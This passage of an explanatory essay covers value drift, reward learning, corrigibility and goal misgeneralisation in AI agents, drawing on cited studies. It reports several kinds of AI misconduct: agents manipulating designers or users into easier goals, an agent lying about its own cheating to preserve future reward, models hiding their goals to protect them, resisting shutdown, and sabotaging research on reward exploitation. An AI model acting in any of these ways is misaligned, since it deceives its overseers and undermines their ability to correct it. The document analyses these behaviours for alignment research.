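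They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same averages and therefore the same optimal behaviour. But in the version where the parents answer independently, the constructed process has to use some odd reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", for example, the correct reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's, which nobody would have meant to teach the child. An uninfluenceable process guarantees that some fact about the environment determines the goal, but the designers still have to pick the right fact.

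### The envelope

One way to make any learning process uninfluenceable is to define the agent's goal by what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to maximize a reward function written in an envelope. If the goal refers to the function somebody wrote there an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the goal refers to whatever will be there in an hour, the agent can write the function itself. But if the goal refers to what would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on, writing its own function doesn't change the goal.

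In general, the designers choose a default policy π and define the reward function by what the agent would have learned under that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) × P(R | hₙ, ρ),

where the sum is over complete histories.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a simulation of the career example. An agent on a small grid can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Every step costs 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two. A standard agent adopts whatever the first parent it asks says, and stays evenly split if it asks nobody. A counterfactual agent's goal is whatever its mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. Both agents know in advance how likely each combination of answers is. After training by trial and error, they settled on these policies:

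| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks its father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
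| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks its father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent wastes steps asking a question whose answer it already knows. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids asking them. Because it has not asked, it still gives the banker's reward function a weight of one half, so it values the money at 5.

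The "true" reward treats the mother's answer as correct, and so does the counterfactual agent's goal. This makes the third case a weak test of the remedy, because the standard agent does badly partly because it asked the parent whose answer didn't count. The second case is more convincing because the parents agree, so the standard agent is wrong whichever parent's answer counts.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to work out a great deal in advance. They also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent", which brings back the problem of matching a term to something in the agent's model.

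### An agent that does not mind being changed

Armstrong's indifferent agent, which neither resists nor encourages a change in its utility function, leaves designers free to modify it later. Suppose it maximizes u and receives a signal to maximize v instead. Its new utility function is

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u),

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. Here u→v means that the signal gets through, and u→u means that a random device permanently blocks it, which is possible but extremely unlikely. The second term takes away what the agent expects to gain by the new utility function, and the third pays it what it would have expected by the old one.

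In the chocolate example, let u count strict bars and v count loose ones. The agent expects to make 10 strict bars if it keeps u and 100 loose bars if it switches to v. After the switch, its utility is the number of loose bars minus 100 plus 10, so it expects a utility of 10 either way and gains nothing by asking a leading question. The constants don't affect its choices after the switch, so it makes 100 loose bars.

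But it also has nothing to gain by asking an honest question, and it won't ask one if asking has any downside. Armstrong notes that designers could add a preference for learning, which would upset the exact balance, but in a way they could calculate. The agent also plans as though its values will never change. Suppose it can make 9 strict bars today or 10 tomorrow, and it knows that it will start maximizing v tonight. It still waits until tomorrow, and so never makes the strict bars. It would also sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. And it may neglect the equipment that delivers the signal to change, or build other agents that don't accept such signals.

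The switch from u to v is value drift, though the designers ordered it.

A draft paper, *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, takes a different approach to building agents that accept correction. Its agent maximizes expected utility across all the utility functions it could end up having, which gives it a reason to manipulate people into changing it. The draft proposes to penalize utility functions with higher values, and also actions that take more effort. In the chocolate example, suppose the agent gets a penalty of 90 if it ends up with the loose definition. A leading question is then worth 100 − 90 = 10, and an honest one is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 = 10. Because the two are worth the same, the agent no longer has a reason to ask the leading question, but it also has no reason to find out what the designers want.

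### When people have not yet decided

A definition can't be a past fact if nobody has settled it yet. Suppose the agent invents a new sweetener and wants to know whether bars made with it count. The designers had no view on this when they launched the agent. An envelope they would have written without the agent wouldn't mention the sweetener either, because the sweetener wouldn't exist. The answer will be whatever they decide, which may depend on how the agent describes the sweetener to them.

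People also revise their decisions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order some. If the assistant aims for her final satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly.

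Carroll and colleagues represent a person's changing outlook, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, by a variable θ. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ. The AI's action affects both the next state of the world and the next value of θ, according to the transition probabilities

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

An agent could aim to maximize *real-time reward*, the sum over time of R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), using the value of θ at each step. It could instead aim to maximize *initial reward*, the same sum with θ fixed at its starting value.

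In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would give the first exposure a reward of −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further exposure +100. Over three steps, the real-time reward is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximizes it will convert him. An AI that maximizes initial reward will leave him alone, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it starts, it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories indefinitely. They call this "reward lock-in". Treating a definition as a past fact carries a similar risk, since it preserves whatever people happened to think on the chosen date.

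The mathematics also cannot show whether Bob's earlier or later preferences should decide what the AI does. Suppose the AI is offering him piano lessons, which he would hate at first and later love. The numbers could be the same, yet many people would now favor his later preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define alignment when preferences change. All eight either encouraged undesirable influence or were so cautious that in many settings the AI could do nothing. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

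Some recent work avoids the difficulty by assuming a fixed reward function. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to influence the preferences people express so that they fit the model assumed in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI systems on people's judgements. It distinguishes the reward function that training learns from a "ground-truth" one. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the reward function of a person who is still learning to maximize it. They prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that none are possible in other cases. These approaches suit someone who knows what she wants but expresses or pursues it badly, rather than someone who is still deciding whether the sweetener counts.

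*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead accepts that interaction will change people's preferences and proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift them. The right baseline depends on context. In education, for example, it might be a human tutor's influence.

A limit of this kind reduces manipulation without removing the motive for it. Suppose the first chocolate agent may raise the probability that its designers adopt the loose definition by at most 0.10, from 0.05 to 0.15. It can expect 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 23.5 bars if it does, compared with 14.5 from an honest question, so it will raise the probability by the full 0.10. The limit might also stop the agent from giving the designers a good reason to change their minds.

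Slow influence is particularly hard to detect afterwards. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become part of its user's preferences. The paper presents this as a risk rather than a measured effect. If it happened, asking the user what she wanted would no longer reveal the problem, because she would sincerely give the answer the system had taught her.

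Designers can leave a definition open but fix the procedure for settling it. They might say at launch that the agent must describe any new ingredient neutrally, let a panel taste it and accept the majority's decision. Their choice of procedure is then a past fact, even though the panel has yet to decide, and an answer to a leading question doesn't count. But "neutrally" is a value term too, and if its meaning is still open, the agent has the same reason to prefer an easy definition of it as it had with "chocolate bar".

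## What trained AI systems show

Designers can write a definition of "chocolate bar" into a hypothetical agent, but nobody can read a trained neural network's values directly. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI systems, consists of a huge set of unlabelled numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network performs well. Researchers have to infer the network's value terms, and what those terms refer to, from its behaviour or internal activity. They face much the same difficulty as the neighbour in the umbrella example, who couldn't tell a new belief from a new taste.

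### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

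This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain the concept.

The reward function correctly rewarded the agent only for getting coins. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level, so the rewards could not favour either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases in which two utility functions have the same optimal policies throughout training. If their optimal actions differ greatly outside training, a training method that guarantees only good performance in training may produce an agent with the wrong utility function. The goal a network acquires then depends on what it learns most easily,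 and moving right seems to have been easier to learn than looking for coins.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) did not change the training levels and instead used an algorithm for concept extrapolation, the approach Armstrong had proposed. The agent kept learning in the test levels without reward information, and it turned back for coins in a situation where a standard agent got stuck.

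Even "go to the right-hand end" was an ambiguous description of the agent's goal. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped there, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

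The agent may have valued the coin and falsely believed that it was at the end. The coin was on the screen, which is evidence against this, but the network may not have recognised a coin in an unfamiliar place. An agent that was still looking for the coin might also run through the wall, so that behaviour doesn't show whether the agent valued the coin. The experiment does rule out drift between training and testing, because the weights stayed the same. If the agent had a value term at all, it had probably never referred to the coin.

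Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell whether a policy has a goal. It compares how well an agent's path is explained by the agent heading for some goal and by a policy not optimised for any goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a path to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, and gave a path that got stuck when the starting point moved a probability of about 0.07. The method can also estimate which square the agent was heading for, but not whether the agent's goal was the square itself or something it thought was there.

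### What further training does to a maze agent

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how an agent's training history affects what it pursues. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with another object. To test the agents, they placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

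Training did not require these choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often an agent would choose one object over the other. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. But in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, colour mattered more, and an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So the result of one experiment doesn't reliably predict which feature will matter more in another.

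Goals learned in the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an agent values each feature separately, and training changes those values only until the current target is worth a fixed amount. As a simplified example, suppose the fixed amount is 10 and shapes are twice as salient as colours, which in this model means they gain value four times as fast. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 8 and "red" a value of 2. A red diamond is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 8, of which 6.4 goes to "diamond" and 1.6 to "red", raising "red" to 3.6. The agent now values a red diamond at 10 and a red cross at 8 + 3.6 = 11.6, so it would still prefer the red cross, although its latest training rewarded only red diamonds.

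If an agent's choices change after the second stage, it may have acquired a new ranking of the objects, or it may have wanted "whatever earns reward" all along and learned that this now refers to something else. The maze tests can't distinguish these explanations, because the agent is never told during testing which object earns the reward.

### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers can put such questions to language models, which are networks trained to predict text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question 10 times in each order, so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like a preference.

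They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the utilities into a probability. If x is ahead by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

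For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted function correctly predicted 92.0% of the preferences that were not used to fit it, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest. In large models, simple readouts of the network's internal activity predicted the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities.

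This is good evidence that the answers have a consistent order, but it doesn't show what the words in the descriptions refer to. In the outcome "You stop an attempt to shut you down", for example, "you" could mean the current conversation, the weights or a character the model is playing. If a later version of the model ranked this outcome lower, its values might have drifted, or it might interpret "you" differently. The descriptions are too short to describe the outcomes fully, so a changed answer alone doesn't show drift.

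The study comes closest to separating beliefs from values in its questions about gambles. Some questions stated the probabilities. Others described an uncertain event, such as an upcoming election, and left the model to estimate the probabilities. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results.

Researchers could use the same kind of question to detect a change of belief. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 10 to one election result, 0 to the other and 7 to the election before anyone knows the result. This implies that it gives the first result a probability of 0.7. If it reads some news and lowers the election's utility to 4 while still assigning 10 and 0 to the two results, its belief has changed but not its ranking of the results. Mazeika and colleagues used the gambles to measure consistency, not to track how a model responds to news.

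"Utility Engineering" also describes an attempt to change the preferences of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by training it to answer like a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This increase doesn't show whether the model acquired the assembly's values or learned that "Which do you prefer?" now meant "Which would the assembly prefer?"

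### Trading agents under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, evaluated language-model agents for "goal drift", which they define as a tendency to deviate from an assigned goal over time. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it covers more than value drift.

Each agent managed a portfolio for a fictional firm. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its text, told it either to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio or to maximise profits. It then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but never instructed it to switch. For example, an agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure but only 60% with it had a drift score of 0.2.

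When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Adding to the prompt that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit.

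These scores don't show whether an agent has changed how it ranks its values or what it believes a value term refers to. Suppose an agent's underlying value is to do what Apex Capital wants. The system prompt is evidence that the firm wants lower emissions, and an email from an unhappy stakeholder is evidence that it wants profits. An agent that gives in to the email may only be updating its beliefs about what the firm wants, perhaps too readily. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, for example towards pension funds. That is consistent with the agent updating its beliefs, but also with it having always valued helping pensioners and now giving this more weight than its instructions.

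At the end of a run, the researchers also asked agents to state their goals. Models that had drifted more were more likely to name the wrong goal. But this doesn't show that their values had changed, because an agent would also name the wrong goal if only its belief about what the firm wanted had changed.

Agents may instead copy whatever they find in their own transcripts. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, though random strings contain no evidence about what the firm wants. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with one meaningless message of the same length usually had much less effect, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. The researchers consider the evidence for copying only suggestive, since most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.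 If they are right about copying, some goal drift happens because the agent fails to act on a goal it still has, which is neither learning nor value drift.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, all from 2025 or earlier. Apart from GPT-4o mini, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

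In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued to seek profit.

Menon and colleagues also found that clearer instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly once the prompt specified that its budget included the stocks it already held. The researchers suggest that a model may have been uncertain about the intended goal, which would be ignorance of a referent, or may have interpreted the prompt to suit preferences it already had, which would be a bias. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but giving the same vague prompt with the two goals swapped would help. A model that prefers low emissions should drift from the profit goal but not from the emissions goal, whereas an uncertain model might make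 mistakes with both.

### Whose reward?

Reinforcement learning might also produce a model that pursues reward for its own sake. Its value term would be "my reward", a *de se* term, and it isn't obvious how much "my" covers. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a post on LessWrong, describes two possibilities. An on-episode reward-seeker seeks reward only in the current episode, which is one training task from start to finish. A beyond-episode reward-seeker seeks reward for a larger self, such as every running copy of the same weights.

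Suppose a model has cheated on a programming task and must report what it did in a separate episode. An honest report earns a reward of 1, and a false one earns 0. But an honest report also lets the developers close the loophole, which reduces the model's reward by 0.2 in each of 20 later episodes. An on-episode reward-seeker reports honestly because it counts only the reward from the current episode. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also counts the later losses, so it lies because an honest report would be worth 1 − 20 × 0.2 = −3.

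If no training episode affects another, pursuing either goal earns the same reward, just as pursuing the coin or the end of the level did. Training can favour one goal over the other only if episodes interact, or if pursuing the wider goal wastes effort.

The LessWrong post argues that models may start out with beyond-episode goals, because the text they learn from usually treats an AI system as one entity with one name. Interacting episodes would then push them towards on-episode goals, although a model that understood this pressure might hide its beyond-episode goal to protect it. For near-future reward-seekers, the post tentatively estimates a 55% chance of on-episode goals, a 25% chance of beyond-episode goals that the model hides to protect them, and a 20% chance of beyond-episode goals that it doesn't protect in this way.

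The researcher Alex Meinke has challenged two arguments for expecting reward goals to be indexical, meaning tied to the present episode. One appeals to the personas that a model learns from text. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* treats these as an important part of how AI assistants behave, but leaves open whether later training adds other goals. Meinke replies that the same reasoning could favour goals about something in the real world. As mild evidence, he cites a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards and then tried to sabotage research on preventing this, so that future instances of itself could get reward easily. The LessWrong post describes similar behaviour and calls the evidence weak, because researchers had built that model specifically to exploit its rewards.

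The other argument is that training several agents together forces each to care about its own reward. Meinke finds this plausible but points out that models also learn to hand work to copies of themselves and to continue long tasks from summaries of their earlier work. Both kinds of training reward a model for identifying with its other instances, and he expects them to be much more common today than training in which agents compete.

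Both sides rely mainly on guesses about how training works. The LessWrong post also suggests that changing a model's understanding of its "self" could be enough to turn one kind of reward-seeker into the other. As with the diamond maximizer and carbon-14, the facts may not determine which copies and episodes "my reward" includes, so this change may involve more than learning a fact about who the model is.

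In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo also argues that "reward" has no clear meaning once training stops. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has countered that a model could care about the reward it would get if its current episode were part of the training data. Ngo replies that this condition is unclear in many cases, such as when the model's own actions determine whether the episode is included. He expects such a model to gradually come to care more about outcomes in the world.

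### Two conjectures about later change

Ngo's expectation is part of a broader conjecture that agents will come to represent their old values as special cases of simpler, more general ones. A system that values both obedience and human morality might end up valuing "what the human would have wanted, in some idealized setting". One that values appearing trustworthy and forming emotional bonds with people might end up valuing influence over them. Ngo thinks a preference for simplicity drives this process and a tendency to preserve existing values holds it back. What counts as simple depends on the concepts the agent uses to predict the world, so learning new concepts could change which values it adopts.

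Ngo also describes the reverse process. A system that values resources might come to value only money after further training in which money is the only resource. He acknowledged that AI systems had not yet provided clear examples of even the corresponding high-level process for beliefs. Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist fits his idea of a conservative tendency, but maze agents are very different from the systems he has in mind.

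Another conjecture concerns future systems that learn somewhat as human brains do, with one process improving the system's model of the world and another adjusting its desires. Designers could stop adjusting the desires once the system had one they liked, so that the system would not learn to exploit mistakes in its reward. But the system would have to keep learning about the world, and this would keep changing the concepts that its desires are about.

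Suppose a system wants to help people, and its concept of helping gives a weight of 0.7 to doing what a person asks and 0.3 to leaving them better off. When a smoker asks for cigarettes, the system would rather provide them than refuse and keep her healthier. Further experience changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and the system now prefers to refuse. Its desire to help is as strong as before, but its values have drifted because it ranks the same two fully described outcomes differently.

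Critics of this conjecture point out that current language models already make sensible moral judgements about unfamiliar cases. Its defenders reply that these cases aren't truly unfamiliar, because the models' training text includes a lot of science fiction and people's reactions to it. They may be right, but then the conjecture is hard to test on such models, since any case researchers can describe may resemble something in that text.

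### An experiment that varies only the referent

None of these experiments changes what a goal term refers to while keeping everything else the same. A version of the trading test could do this. Suppose an agent is instructed to cut the emissions of "the fund you work for" but can afford a cut at only one of two funds, North and South. A staff register lists it as working for North.

Some copies of the agent then receive a corrected register that lists them under South. Control copies get the same message with "North" in place of "South", so the two messages differ by a single word. A third group gets an email arguing that South deserves the cut whichever fund employs the agent. If both the corrected register and the email lead agents to choose South, further questions can show why:

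| Question | Agent with a new belief about the referent | Agent with a new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Which fund gets the cut? | South | South |
| Which fund do you work for? | South | North |
| If you were certain that you worked for North, which fund would you choose? | North | South |
| A later correction moves you back to North. Which fund gets the cut now? | North | South |

The third question is the most informative, and is the same check that worked for the agent in the hangar. The researchers could also vary how often the register is wrong. If the agent is learning, it should ignore unreliable corrections. They could check for copying by removing the agent's earlier purchases from its transcript and asking again.

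Language models sometimes treat hypothetical questions as role-play, so the third question would work better as a separate trial in which the agent has conclusive evidence about its employer and real control of the simulated budget. Researchers could run the same trials before and after further training, which changes the model's weights. If a model's choice in the third question depended on small differences in wording, the model might have no settled ranking, and then neither column would describe it.

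## Value drift or ordinary learning

The proposed experiment with two funds can separate a new belief from a new ranking only if the agent already had a ranking that covered both funds. An agent that has just discovered carbon-14, or a person who has just learned that there are no ghosts, may have had no ranking that covered the discovery. Writers disagree about such cases. Some say that a fixed utility function already covers everything a rational agent could learn. Others say that some discoveries force the agent to make a new choice, while a third group says that people discover their own values much as they discover other facts. Still others doubt that capable agents have fixed goals at all.

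### Treating every question as a question of fact

On the Bayesian view, a rational agent's utilities for fully described outcomes never change. Learning what a value term refers to is like learning any other fact about the world, and can change only the agent's expected utilities. The agent in the hangar clearly fits this view, but so do many other cases, because an agent can restate almost any uncertainty about its values as uncertainty about a fact. For example, if it doesn't know whether carbon-14 diamonds count, it can treat this as uncertainty about what its designers would have said if asked at launch, and assign a probability to "yes" and to "no".

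This move can explain away any change in values. In Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*, Benedick remarks that a man may love a meat in his youth and be unable to stand it when he is old. A Bayesian could say that the man's utility function never changed, because it always gave a high value to eating it before sixty and a low value to eating it afterwards. If a utility function can depend on time, some fixed function fits any reversal, so the claim that utilities never change is empty.

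The claim regains some content if it is limited to facts that the earlier agent already treated as relevant, so that it would have given something up to learn them before choosing. The agent in the hangar would give something up to get a star reading before it positions its shield, but the young man ordering tonight's dinner would give up nothing to find out first whether he will dislike mutton at sixty.

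With this condition the Bayesian view is plausible, but it no longer covers every case. An agent that has never heard of neutrons can't want to know whether its designers would have counted carbon-14. If the designers had never heard of neutrons either, there may be no fact about what they would have said.

### Choices that the old values did not settle

The rival view is that the facts and the agent's old values together sometimes don't settle a question, so the agent's decision adds to its values.

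Suppose a diamond maximizer can buy one of two machines. The larger machine will make 100 diamonds, half of them from carbon-14, and the smaller will make 90, all from ordinary carbon. The larger machine is better if carbon-14 diamonds count, by 100 to 90, but the smaller is better if they don't, by 90 to 50. Before the agent knew about neutrons, it would have bought the larger machine.

If the agent now buys the smaller one, whether its values have drifted depends on whether "100 diamonds" fully described an outcome. If the agent cared about isotopes all along, the description was incomplete and its values haven't drifted. If it didn't care, the description was complete and its ranking has reversed, so its values have drifted. But its old values left open whether it cared about isotopes before it had the concept. The definition of drift works well for the agent on the wrong planet, but it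 doesn't settle this case.

Bayesians can object that adding to a ranking is not the same as changing it. An agent that decides where carbon-14 belongs in its ranking contradicts none of its earlier preferences between outcomes it could tell apart, so "drift" seems too strong a word. But additions can still matter a great deal. Two diamond maximizers could start with identical values, only add to their rankings, and end up disagreeing about what to do with a warehouse of carbon-14.

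A new distinction may also change the agent's old values. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that the values of humans and other animals are not limited to the explicit representations of value they use to make decisions, because value can also lie in how a mind represents the space of possibilities. An agent that lumps all carbon together already treats isotopes alike before it assigns a utility to anything. If Aronowitz is right, splitting the category changes the agent's values in some way even if every stored utility stays the same.

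### A theorem about refining values

If new distinctions require new valuations, an agent needs a way to decide whether drawing those distinctions is worth the effort. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a counterpart to Good's theorem for this decision.

They work in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a version of decision theory in which probabilities and desirabilities attach to the same things, namely propositions. "I make diamonds" is a proposition, and so is "it rains", so the framework needs no separate lists of acts, states and outcomes. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could come true. If A can come true in two ways, B₁ and B₂, then

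U(A) = q × U(A ∧ B₁) + (1 − q) × U(A ∧ B₂),

where ∧ means "and", and q is the probability of B₁ given A.

London and Mohseni extend this with an operation called refinement. The agent starts with a limited stock of propositions from a much larger stock that it has not thought through. When it notices a distinction between B₁ and B₂ that it had not considered, it replaces one of its available acts, A, with two finer acts, A ∧ B₁ and A ∧ B₂, and gives each a utility and a probability.

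In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first, "divide the orange" seems to mean that one person's gain is the other's loss. After thinking or talking about it, they find that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly the rind. "Divide the orange" then turns out to cover several different acts, and giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker suits both of them better than cutting the fruit in half.

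The agent doesn't know in advance what it will find, but it can have probabilities for the possible results. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities that the two finer acts will turn out to have. London and Mohseni impose two main conditions:

- *Reflection*: the agent's present utility for A equals the average utility it expects A to have after refinement, so U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂].
- *Uncertainty*: the agent gives some positive probability to u₁ and u₂ being different.

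The theorem also requires that both finer acts have nonzero probability given A, that A is currently one of the agent's best acts, and that refining A doesn't itself lower the agent's utility. Under these conditions, the agent's best act after refinement has strictly higher expected utility than its best act now.

The larger of two unequal numbers is greater than any weighted average of them if both weights are positive. By the reflection condition, the expected value of that average is the present utility of A. So an agent that can pick the better half of A should expect more utility than it gets from A as a whole.

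Suppose making diamonds is worth 6 to an agent, and its only alternative is worth 5. The agent thinks there is an even chance that it will decide isotopes don't matter and value both kinds of diamond at 6. Otherwise it will value one kind at 8 and the other at 4, but it doesn't know which. Its present plan would make equal numbers of each, so the plan's average value is 6 in either case and the reflection condition holds. If the agent thinks first and then makes the kind it values more, it can expect a value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.

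Good's theorem guarantees only that free evidence does no harm in expectation. London and Mohseni get a strict gain because they split the act the agent was going to choose. They also allow for costs. If each refinement costs the same and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next gain at least covers the cost. In the example, an hour's thought is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.

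The agent gains from distinguishing the isotopes only if it can control how much of each it produces. If its only furnace produces a fixed mixture, deciding that one isotope is worth 8 and the other 4 leaves the output worth 6, because the distinction gives the agent no new action to choose.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem measures the gain by the utilities the agent has afterwards. Suppose an agent values every diamond at 6, and a coin toss will give it an arbitrary preference for one colour of box. On heads it will value diamonds in blue boxes at 12 and diamonds in red boxes at 0, and on tails the reverse. If half the boxes are blue, the average stays at 6 and the two utilities differ, so both conditions hold. The agent can then expect 12 by choosing the favoured colour, an apparent gain of 6. Yet it has learned nothing, and a diamond in the favoured box is still worth 6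 by the values it had before the toss. In the hangar, by contrast, the agent measured the benefit of a star reading by utilities that never changed.

London and Mohseni can reply that a whim about boxes is not a refinement. They say they are modelling a more precise specification of commitments the agent already endorses, not experiences that transform a person's preferences. That is a fair reply, but the restriction is part of their interpretation of the mathematics, not a condition of the theorem. The theorem therefore can't show that a given change was learning. It gives an agent a reason to reflect if the agent already has grounds for trusting where its reflection will lead.

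They also prove results about conflict. An agent torn between compassion and honesty may discover a more specific act that does better on both counts, such as telling a friend a hard truth gently, and then it needn't decide how to trade one off against the other. The theorem assumes that the agent gives some weight to finding such an act, so it comes close to assuming its conclusion. In bargaining, both sides expect to gain from refinement if they might turn out to care about different parts of what they are dividing. In the most favourable case, where each cares only about the part that the other doesn't want, both payoffs double.

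The result for zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses, needs more qualification. After one player refines an act, the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero. This doesn't apply to chess or poker, whose rules keep the game zero-sum however finely the players think about it. The theorem as stated requires only that the players' surprises aren't perfectly opposed, but the proof also assumes, among other things, that the surprises have no tendency to go in opposite directions.

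### When the old categories disappear

Refinement covers only some changes of ontology. When an agent refines an act, it keeps every old proposition, and each one is equivalent to some combination of new ones. "This is carbon" becomes "this is carbon-12, carbon-14 or some other isotope". The diamond maximizer's problem therefore fits the model well.

De Blanc's corridor isn't a case of refinement, because its new middle cell corresponds about equally to two old cells, so no set of new cells exactly matches old cell 2. The heat-loving species with its theory of caloric is even further from refinement, since no combination of statements about moving particles means that a fluid is flowing into the house.

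London and Mohseni mention a way to handle acts that an agent has never thought of. The agent includes a catch-all proposition, roughly "I do something I haven't considered", and refines it when it thinks of a new act. This is useful for additions. An agent might know that a new furnace would be worth 10 in every outcome it can list, and give those outcomes a total probability of 0.9. If it puts the average utility of everything it can't list at −100, the furnace is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the agent might decline to use it.

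But a catch-all doesn't help when something the species valued turns out not to exist. If the species attached its utility to the flow of caloric and then learns that there is no caloric, the operation doesn't specify what else to attach that utility to. The operation requires the old propositions to be a coarse version of the complete set, and a theory that was simply wrong isn't a coarse version of the right one.

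The reflection condition, which requires an agent's present valuation to match the later one it expects, can also fail. The woman whose whole ethics depended on her ancestors' ghosts doesn't trust her later self enough to value things now as she expects to value them later.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

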